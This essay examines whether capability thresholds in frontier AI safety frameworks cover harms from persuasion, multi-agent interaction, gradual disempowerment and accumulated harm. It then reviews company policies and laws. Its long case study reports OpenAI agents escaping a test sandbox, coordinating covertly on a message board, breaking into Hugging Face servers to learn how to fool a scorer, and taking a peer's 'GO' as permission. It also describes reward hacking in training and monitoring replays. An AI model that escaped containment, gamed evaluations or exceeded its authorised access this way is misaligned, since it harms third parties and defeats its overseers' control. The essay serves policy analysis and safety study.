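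A lasting shift of 1.9 points on one issue is small, but it matters more when one model pushes many people in the same direction. Suppose a million people each have one conversation that shifts their opinion by this amount. If the persuaders push in random directions, the shifts largely cancel, and average opinion typically moves by about 0.002 points (1.9 divided by the square root of a million). If everyone talks to the same model with the same slant, average opinion moves by the full 1.9 points. The companies that supply the models could create such a slant by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

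The experiments did not show this happening. The researchers had instructed the models to persuade, and people don't usually ask a chatbot to change their minds about a policy someone else chose. Participants were paid strangers who focused on the conversation for about 14 minutes, which would be hard for a campaign to arrange with a million voters. Rival campaigns would also push in opposite directions. The result supports the narrower conclusion that persuasion by a widely used model would be hard to see in any single conversation but could still matter in total.

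### Agents that are each tolerable alone

Hammond and colleagues also describe how groups of agents can cause harm that their members would not cause alone. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate. Agents with different goals may fight when both would do better to cooperate. In markets and other settings where people want agents to compete, the agents may cooperate instead, for example by keeping prices high. An agent can do exactly what its owner wants and still contribute to a bad outcome when its owner's interests conflict with somebody else's.

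Of the conditions that make such failures more likely, feedback and spread through a network depend most on the number of agents. In the medicine shortage, each agent's caution gives the others a reason to be more cautious. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gu and colleagues planted one malicious image in a simulated network of up to a million agents. The image spread through the agents' ordinary exchanges until it had compromised the whole network, and the number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For instance, if each compromised agent passed the image to one new agent per round, the image would reach a million agents in about 20 rounds.

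Another experiment suggests that a capability test would not identify which agents to worry about. Vallinder and Hughes had groups of agents play a repeated game in which cooperation benefits everyone, and passed successful strategies to later generations. Agents based on Claude kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Those based on GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and those based on Gemini often fell below 60%. The models had similar capabilities, so the difference seems to come from their tendencies.

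This evidence comes from simulations with models from 2024. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists ways things could go wrong but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. It also says that groups of advanced agents were still rare in early 2025 and mostly confined to controlled settings such as warehouses. That is less true now, and OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board during the attack on Hugging Face. A developer can run many copies of its own agent together before release, but it can't easily reproduce a market full of other companies' agents.

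### Accumulation as a path to collapse

Some researchers argue that these effects could build up into a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI might end human civilisation or permanently cripple it. On the decisive hypothesis, a single superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

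The argument for the accumulative hypothesis has four steps:

1. Different AI systems disrupt different parts of society, such as markets, elections and armed forces.
2. These parts depend on one another, so the disruptions spread and reinforce each other.
3. Repeated disruption reduces society's ability to recover.
4. Once that ability is low enough, a moderate shock causes irreversible collapse.

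Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulating harm with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of older jobs, and surveillance has destroyed trust in government. An AI-driven cyber attack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, distrust prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The first two steps are plausible, but the later ones are harder to support. One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now more connected, and gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but much of the world recovered from it. The paper does not say where the critical thresholds lie. The trigger in the scenario is a cyber attack so large that a capability threshold might well apply to the model behind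 it, but that threshold would not address the preceding years of weakening.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the decline. People interpret events, organise and resist, and he thinks a society would not slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. The objection is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for local recoveries, but the argument does depend on such opposition being too weak to prevent catastrophe.

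How much harm accumulates depends heavily on how quickly society recovers. Suppose AI disruptions remove 1 point of resilience a month from a society that starts with 100, and its institutions repair 10% of the accumulated loss each month. The loss levels off at 10 points, where damage and repair are equal (1 / 0.1). If the disruptions also weaken the institutions so that they repair only 1% a month, the loss heads towards all 100 points. The accumulative hypothesis requires something like the second case. Nobody has measured either rate, and Jedlička does not show that resistance would be enough. He expects conflict over AI to be a major source of disruption itself, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive.

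### Gradual disempowerment

Slow institutional change could be harmful without any collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today, and that this is not automatic. People steer these systems openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because the systems depend on their work. A government that relies on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century.

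If AI does most of the work, the argument goes, people lose the influence they had because institutions needed their labor. The influence they exert openly also weakens, since people without wages have less to spend and less to bargain with. AI may also pursue harmful goals that institutions already reward, and do so more effectively than people did. Loss of influence in one area then spreads to others, as when companies that have grown rich from automation lobby against limits on it. In the end, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, because firms that keep people in charge are slower and more expensive, and so lose to firms that don't.

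Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay comfortable but their share of economic influence shrinks, which could go unnoticed because the economy would be growing. In the extreme one, people can't afford land, energy or food. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become effectively irreversible in both cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this as a separate question, since depending on AI does not necessarily disempower people, and people with little influence may still have realistic ways to regain it.

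The most detailed criticism concerns the claim that losing wages leads to losing control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, points out that income lost by workers goes to owners of capital, who are also people. Even if AI systems somehow earned money, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to citizens. The likely result is therefore a small group of very powerful owners and officials. The notes also argue that this group would be hard to disempower if AI systems were truthful and did what their owners wanted, because the systems would warn the owners and only a few people would need to agree on a response. The critic guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned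 AI.

This is a strong reply to the claim that everyone would lose control. It is a weaker reply to concerns about ordinary citizens, who would have little influence in either case. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares them to citizens of a state that lives on oil revenue and so doesn't need much of their work. It claims that most citizens of such states, including Saudi Arabia, live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia. Some oil states provide well for their citizens but give them little say in government, which is close to the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

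The critic also argues that a sudden takeover would leave no chance to respond, whereas people could study a gradual process as it unfolds and use AI to help correct it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would manage to coordinate, since the pressure to automate also affects the political processes they would need to use. The critic, trying to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, imagines people coming to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the danger. The approval that Claude's users gave to disempowering conversations is slight evidence for such a preference.

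Others question whether the outcome would be bad. In a reply to Kulveit's forum post on *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett compared humans with the aristocrats who lost influence during the industrial revolution, a change few people now regret. The comparison is weaker on Kulveit and colleagues' main worry, because industrial societies still depended on human work, and former aristocrats could share in the influence it brought.

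There is little direct evidence of this harm so far. Economists disagree about whether AI has reduced the hiring of young workers in the jobs most exposed to it, and even a clear fall would not show that people in general were losing influence. A model able to replace most human workers would probably cross several capability thresholds, but the safeguards these trigger, such as securing its weights and refusing to help with weapons, don't affect who earns the income from its work.

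### Whether these harms belong to developers

Many people who accept that such harms are real would still keep them out of frontier safety frameworks. Societies already have product liability for injuries, consumer law for misleading products, and taxes and benefits for economic change. No single developer causes mass unemployment or a decline in public trust, so none could show that it had prevented them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent or defining event, and suggests managing much of it downstream, through how society adopts AI and meets people's economic needs. A framework that covered everything might also divert effort from the few dangers that could kill thousands of people at once.

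Liability is particularly weak against independent harms because courts usually ask whether a product more likely than not caused a particular person's injury. Suppose 100,000 of the chatbot's users would suffer a breakdown in a given week anyway, and a new version adds 1,200. The new version would have caused only about 1.2% of that week's breakdowns, and none of the people it harmed may be able to prove it. The developer could detect the increase by giving the new version to a random half of its users. Each week it would see about 50,600 cases in that half and 50,000 in the other, and after a month the difference would be too large to attribute to chance. The developer would have to recognise the cases, which is difficult, but nobody outside the company can run the comparison.

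The developer can also limit the harm from common-cause failures by releasing updates in stages, which no court or tax authority can do for it. If an update goes to only 1% of users for the first week, a fault that would have harmed 60,000 people harms about 600, and the sudden rise from the usual handful of cases would be easy to notice. If the update went to everyone at once, the company might not be able to pay the compensation.

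The objection is stronger for interaction among agents, where each developer can observe only its own agents. Hammond and colleagues use financial market regulation as a model because a regulator there can observe all the participants. The objection is strongest for slow institutional change. A developer can't decide how a country taxes capital or whether its hospitals keep pharmacists who know how to order medicines, and a company that tried to would itself be taking influence away from the public.

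Even without a capability threshold, a developer can act on the harms it sees. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models, whatever their capabilities. It did so voluntarily and chose its own measures, so it can change them or stop publishing the results.

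## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a test case

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a joint report the same day. The two reports together give enough detail to check the four premises behind capability thresholds against a real case.

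For the joint report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They could not read all of this material themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. They warn that these agents made errors and may have made others that nobody caught.

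### The test and the models

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. Each task specifies a flaw in a program, and the agent has to exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

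Two models took part in the attack. One was Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. The other was an internal research model of similar scale that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents ran on the internal model and 5% on Sol.

OpenAI wanted to measure the full extent of the models' abilities, so it tested them with reduced refusals and without the classifiers that stop customers from using the models for dangerous cyber work. The agents also lacked the instructions and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. This is normal in a capability test, but it left OpenAI relying mainly on the sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

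### From a message board to an attack

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. The next day, some that were stuck on their tasks began leaving notes for each other in an internal service they all used to install software. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there. They handed out assignments, set up mailboxes, and agreed on ways to pause or veto one another's plans. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others.

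Agents also reached the internet. Between 10 and 13 July, according to OpenAI, they used already-public credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, and copied private data and code. About 700 agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

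Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part, though a few agents refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission.

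### Motive and training

OpenAI (2026) gave the first explanation on 21 July, saying that the models were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that most agents were more interested in how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check whether they had also used the intended flaw. They hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's systems about how to fool the scorer.

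An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other test runs. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not check these classifications closely, but the results suggest that OpenAI's first account was incomplete rather than wrong. The attack was also unnecessary. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

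OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it, and received the reward. Another agent had to give a post a particular time, which its tools did not allow, so it took control of the machine and changed the time directly. OpenAI says such probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the internal model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also increased, and OpenAI thinks agents generalised this habit from training with an approved collaboration tool.

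Only OpenAI has described the training, because the joint investigation did not cover it. Training is a likely cause of the attack, since the rewarded behaviour closely resembles what the agents did in July, but a rising rate during training doesn't prove it.

### Whether the group or the test was to blame

According to Politico, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the group of agents did what no single agent would have done. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, replied that the task design, the agents' tools and weak sandboxing explain the incident.

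Some of the evidence supports Russell. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so a lone agent cannot learn how the scorer works and then use that knowledge. On the board, agents near the end of their runs left scripts that reported on the scorer after those runs ended. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They add that this is hard to confirm without more experiments, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. Individual agents also made the crucial discoveries in the attack itself. One found working credentials and the first way to extract private data, and another was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers.

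OpenAI's findings also support much of what Khlaaf says. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software from ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This is the company's own preliminary result, but it suggests that the test conditions strongly affected the models' behavior.

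Those conditions do not fully explain the agents' behavior. Agents had already improvised a message board in May, while training on ordinary tasks such as one that needed a missing protein database file. In July, a few agents declined to join the attack, while hundreds of others under the same conditions took part. A commenter on an investigator's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence suggests a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task. This explanation fits less well with the agents that gave up their own chance of passing, although some of them had written that they would probably fail anyway.

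Khlaaf's explanation best accounts for why so many agents looked for a way to cheat, while Russell's best accounts for how one agent's discovery led to an attack by 700 agents. Both are reasons not to rely on a capability score, which would not normally reflect the effects of impossible tasks, weak isolation or many other agents.

### The threshold had already been crossed

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, treats Sol as High in cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards against severe harm before it deploys a model. Only the Critical level also requires them during development, regardless of whether the company plans to release the model. Sol had therefore reached a threshold that required safeguards, but only for deployment. The agents in the test ran without many of the safeguards that applied when customers used Sol.

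OpenAI's technical report does not give a capability level for the internal model, which did most of the damage. In July the company called it even more capable than Sol. If it was at High, the same gap existed, and a requirement that begins at release would never have applied because OpenAI did not plan to release the model. If it was at Critical, the framework already required safeguards during development, and OpenAI either had not recognised the level or had not met the requirement.

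The level may not have been settled, because the test was meant to measure the internal model's cyber abilities. Safeguards that apply only above a threshold cannot cover the test that decides whether a model has crossed it, unless the developer assumes beforehand that it has.

AI Lab Watch points out that the High standard covers the risk of a misaligned model escaping human control, including when the company deploys the model internally. But the standard requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it is unclear whether a capability test counts as internal deployment.

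OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra in August and says that it was not involved in the attack. Its later placement at Critical is therefore not evidence of the level of the models that were involved.

### Warnings and the monitoring replay

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents, and it did not need new findings about their capabilities to do so. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using the board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service behind the board. OpenAI fixed the problems it knew about and resumed cyber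 tests two days later.

OpenAI had been monitoring the written reasoning of its internal coding agents and of many models in training, but it did not do so in these tests. It now requires such monitoring in all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as Sol has tools. In August it said its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI reports that in a later replay of the incident, the new monitoring raised an alert more than 30 hours before the original breach.

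OpenAI ran the replay itself, on an incident it already understood. It had adjusted its monitor during the investigation to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack, so the result may overstate how well the system would catch something new. One replay also cannot measure how often the system would raise false alarms. An early alert helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody did so adequately in June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

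### Breaches at other companies

Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed breaches during tests in 2026. Anthropic announced three in July, all caused by misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to find unknown flaws to escape a sandbox that the company says it had tested.

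Misconfigured tests are weak evidence that developers set their thresholds too high. A lower threshold would have helped only if crossing it had brought stricter controls on testing, and a developer can check a test's configuration whatever the model's capability level. But thresholds contribute to this danger indirectly, because developers remove safeguards to test whether a model has crossed a threshold. A scheme that depends on such tests needs to protect outsiders during the tests.

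### What happens to the four premises

The incident does not undermine the premise that severe harm requires a listed capability. The attack depended on hacking skill, which OpenAI tracks, and Sol had already reached the High level. A weaker model could have used the public credentials, but it might not have found the software flaws that let the agents get further. The damage was serious for Hugging Face but well short of the catastrophes that thresholds are meant to prevent.

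We can't judge from this case whether each domain can be assessed alone. The agents combined hacking with coordination and with attempts to deceive an automated scorer, and OpenAI's framework has a threshold only for the hacking. But because the model was at High in cybersecurity, the case can't show what several below-threshold skills would achieve together. The agents also passed up one combination that might have been informative. An agent with access to an email account proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and another agent rejected the idea as social engineering.

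The premise that capability measured in testing bounds capability in use holds up less well. Suppose each isolated agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way into a system. If 1,200 agents search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%. If that agent posts its method and the others can use it, nearly every agent has about a 70% chance of getting in, but a test of isolated agents would still measure 0.1%.

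OpenAI accepts that the agents achieved much more by sharing work than any one of them might have alone. The incident therefore contradicts the premise in cases where a developer tests agents separately and they later find a way to work together. It does not show how large the effect of sharing work is, because neither report compares the group with a single agent given the same total computation.

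The attack most clearly contradicts the premise that risk can be judged one model and one event at a time. OpenAI had set up each run as a separate test, but a discovery in one quickly changed what agents could do in hundreds of others. Agents running on the two models also helped each other. Those running on Sol reproduced an attack that the internal model's agents had developed, and used a Hugging Face credential from the shared board to read protected data. An assessment of Sol alone would have missed that help.

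The effects of the runs also continued after they ended. On 19 July, agents running on a third model regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems by using material that earlier agents had left behind. This model came from the same family as Astra but had different later training, and it had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The danger in its test came partly from earlier agents' work that OpenAI had not yet found.

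## What company policies and laws ask below the thresholds

OpenAI's framework required few safeguards for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running in a test, not in a deployed product. Other rules depend on how much computation went into a model, how much access it has, or what stage of training it has reached, so they can apply to a model below every capability threshold.

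Laws and company policies bind companies to very different degrees. A state can penalise a company that breaks a law, but a company can rewrite its own promises, and some policy passages only describe what the company hopes to achieve.

### After a below-threshold result

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires little once a model has tested below the thresholds. It covers deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results before release and can "recommend no further action" if the automated tests stay under levels that OpenAI chose in advance. Models that OpenAI fine-tunes or distils from one already judged below the High threshold ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a large gain in capability. But fine-tuning can change a model's tendencies without making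 it more capable, as the experiments on emergent misalignment showed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, promises more for models below the thresholds. Every three to six months, the company will publish a Risk Report on all the models it offers to the public, however weak. Each report must describe the models' capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic published its first report in February 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the company's chief executive, links to a redacted report from August.

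Anthropic's Risk Reports may come six months apart, and each covers models as of a cutoff date up to 30 days before publication. A model released just after the cutoff could go about seven months without appearing in a report. Anthropic promises an earlier analysis if a public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A less capable model with worse tendencies would not meet that condition, although Anthropic also publishes system cards when it releases models.

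The laws use training compute as their trigger rather than capabilities. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵. A model can exceed both figures without reaching any company's capability threshold.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they meet the AI Act. For the models it covers, OpenAI says it documents why the remaining systemic risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. The duty to make this argument does not depend on a capability threshold. But OpenAI judges these risks mostly by capability tiers, so its argument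 for a weak model could consist largely of placing it in a low tier.

Triggers based on training computation also leave out small specialised models. A biological design tool may take far less computation to train than a chatbot, even if the two are dangerous together. SB 53 also applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

### Triggers based on use and access

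Anthropic's policy contains the clearest usage trigger, a condition based on where and how people use a system. Its table of dangers has four rows and a column headed "Capability or usage threshold". Two rows concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns AI that automates research. The fourth, "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Such a system needs only a "moderate" capacity for independent action and subterfuge to meet the threshold.

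Anthropic expects this row to apply first to AI systems that AI companies use in their own work. These systems could tamper with the training of their successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. The row might later apply to systems in government.

Anthropic recommends that the developer of a system in this position make a strong argument that the system will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. At first, the argument can rest largely on what the system cannot do. As that becomes harder to establish, the developer would probably also have to restrict the system's access, review its code, monitor it and show that it does not tend to deceive people.

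The row is still narrow, because it covers only sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Deleting a live database, as Replit's agent did, would not meet that condition. A fatal fault shared by the agents that order medicines for many hospitals would probably not meet it either.

Anthropic also separates its recommendations for the whole industry from its own commitments. The strong argument against sabotage is a recommendation. Anthropic expects to meet it but says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations regardless of what its competitors do. It does promise to describe its systems' capabilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk in its Risk Reports.

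Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Under the policy then in force, crossing the threshold would have required an "affirmative case", an argument that identified the main misalignment risks and explained how the company had reduced them. Anthropic still published a written argument, a sabotage risk report, for Opus 4.6 in February because it had already promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That promise also depended on capability, but Anthropic set the bar low enough that an uncertain test result did not decide whether anyone wrote the argument.

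### A waiting period for new models

Amodei announced Anthropic's newest measure on 30 November 2026. The company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes this as a trial for models that advance the frontier, with the 14 days starting when training ends. During that time, Anthropic can still use a model for safety and security research if it has confirmed the model is safe to use internally.

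The wait gives researchers time to study a model before it influences its successors. The trial wait is at most about a quarter of the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. He said Anthropic might lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic also postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January, and Amodei said no safety incident prompted the delay.

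The waiting period does not depend on whether a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which is useful because the company has found that threshold hard to define. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The company also treats the threshold as crossed if AI progress reaches twice both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause.

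In July, Anthropic clarified that the second test depends on the actual pace of progress. If progress stayed constant only because AI's help offset a slowdown elsewhere, the model would not cross the threshold. The Straits Times reports that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Under the July wording, that finding alone would not mean a model had crossed the threshold. The waiting period would still apply to the next model that advanced the frontier.

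### OpenAI's rules for training and internal use

The rules OpenAI has introduced since the Hugging Face attack start to apply well before a model's release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour), whatever the model can do at the time.

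OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI's "aspirational north star" is for the documentation to amount to a safety case, but it doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In September it was still writing a framework to codify the practices.

By 18 November, OpenAI described some of this as current practice. It said it now divides a model's development into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet be confident of a model's tendencies. It trains frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape or contact agents that should be isolated from them. It also monitors every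 internal deployment in which a frontier model uses tools.

These measures would have applied to the internal model in July even if OpenAI had placed it below every threshold. But OpenAI sets these rules itself and says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions.

The rules also depend on which models count as "frontier". OpenAI did not count GPT-4.1 as a frontier model, although it was among the models that often resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's simulation. A company that decides this for itself can exempt a model with bad tendencies from rules written to catch those tendencies.

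OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, has no such limit. The company reorganised it in October around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to what people intend. But the spec is an aim, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect it.

### Combined abilities and added software

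Company policies mainly address combinations within a single domain. OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from idea to release. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons similarly depends on whether a well-funded team could use a model to get from design to dissemination without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need.

OpenAI's framework recognises one combination of abilities from different domains, which it calls "long-range autonomy". It defines this as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyber attack, without human direction and with successful social engineering where necessary. This resembles the factory attack that begins with tricking an employee. However, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment only if the model is already at High or Critical in a tracked domain,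 so the rule doesn't apply to a model that is middling at both hacking and deception. Anthropic's table of dangers has no row for cyber attack.

The policies also differ in how they account for other companies' models. Anthropic promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. This at least prevents two companies from each reporting only that its own model adds little risk. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It would first have to judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

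OpenAI promises in its framework to account for amplification by testing models with the best available scaffolds, the highest-capability settings and almost no refusals. It treats the result as a lower bound on what a model can do and says it will reassess its tests as techniques improve. Enabling fine-tuning, releasing a model's weights or adding significant features can also require a new assessment. The framework doesn't specify the size of the safety margin or a fixed schedule for retesting.

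Anthropic's 2023 policy set a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as extra training, and required new tests every three months. In 2024 the company dropped the buffer, saying the science was not mature enough to predict the right size. It also began requiring new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements made after training, instead of every three months. Anthropic admitted at the time that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts, and that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. The current policy has no numerical margin, but the Risk Reports require regular reassessment.

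The EU Code is more specific about elicitation. It tells companies to put as much effort into elicitation as realistic misusers could, and to test with scaffolding and tools like those the model is expected to be used with. It also lists sources of risk that companies should consider, including a model's propensities, its access to tools, its number of users and its interactions with other AI systems. The Code comes closest of the instruments here to naming all four hazards, but it lets companies decide how much weight to give each one.

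### Harm spread over many users

OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Small harms could add up to that much, but its criteria for choosing domains exclude most harm that builds up slowly.

When OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said that the risk did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It kept other measures, including investigations of influence operations and a ban on using its products to manipulate political views. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025.

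The law brought manipulation back into OpenAI's policies. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI sets tiers for the other three risks but calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring is a reasonable way to look for an effect too small to see in any one conversation, but the framework doesn't specify how large an effect would make OpenAI act.

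SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes most accumulated harm. It covers only risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, "arising from a single incident". If a chatbot contributed to 1,200 separate deaths a week, those deaths would not meet this definition.

A common-cause failure could count as a single incident, since one faulty update might harm hundreds of patients on the same day. But the law also limits catastrophic risk to cases where the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades its developer's or user's control, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyber attack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. An unintentional error in a drug order would probably fit none of these.

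OpenAI's rules for updating the reports it writes under the EU Code also give little weight to growth in use. The company says it will revise a report if a model's use or its integration into OpenAI's systems materially increases risk. Every six months, it considers updating the reports on its most capable models, but treats an update as unnecessary if their capabilities have not materially changed. OpenAI could therefore leave a report unchanged at the six-month review even if the model's users had doubled, unless it had separately decided that the growth increased risk.

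Anthropic's Risk Reports include an overall assessment across deployed models, but they deal with catastrophic risks, which the policy describes as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. The policy says it "is not designed to be comprehensive" and leaves other harms to Anthropic's usage rules and its research on social effects.

### The four hazards and the rules that cover them

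The table lists the measures in each policy, law or code that apply to models below the capability thresholds. "Binding" means that a law requires the measure, "promise" means that a company has committed to it, and "aim" means that the company only recommends it or hopes to achieve it. The EU Code is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the AI Act are binding.

| Instrument | Harmful tendencies | Combinations | Amplification | Accumulated harm |
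|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | Promise: report on behaviour (3.3). Aim: argue against sabotage in high-stakes settings (1) | Whole-project weapons thresholds only (1) | Promise: new report every 3–6 months (3.1) | Promise: overall assessment, catastrophic risks only (3.3) |
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Misalignment report starts at High (2.3) | Promise: biology tests across five stages (3.1) | Promise: best scaffolds (3.1); new tests after major changes (3.2) | Largely excluded by "instantaneous or irremediable" (2.1) |
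| OpenAI: training and deployment rules | Promise: safety review at each stage. Aim: full safety cases for training | Promise: teams of models test isolation | Promise: protections matched to access | Promise: monitoring in most deployments |
| California: SB 53 | Binding: assess internal models that might evade oversight (22757.12) | No separate rule | No elicitation standard | Excluded by "single incident" (22757.11) |
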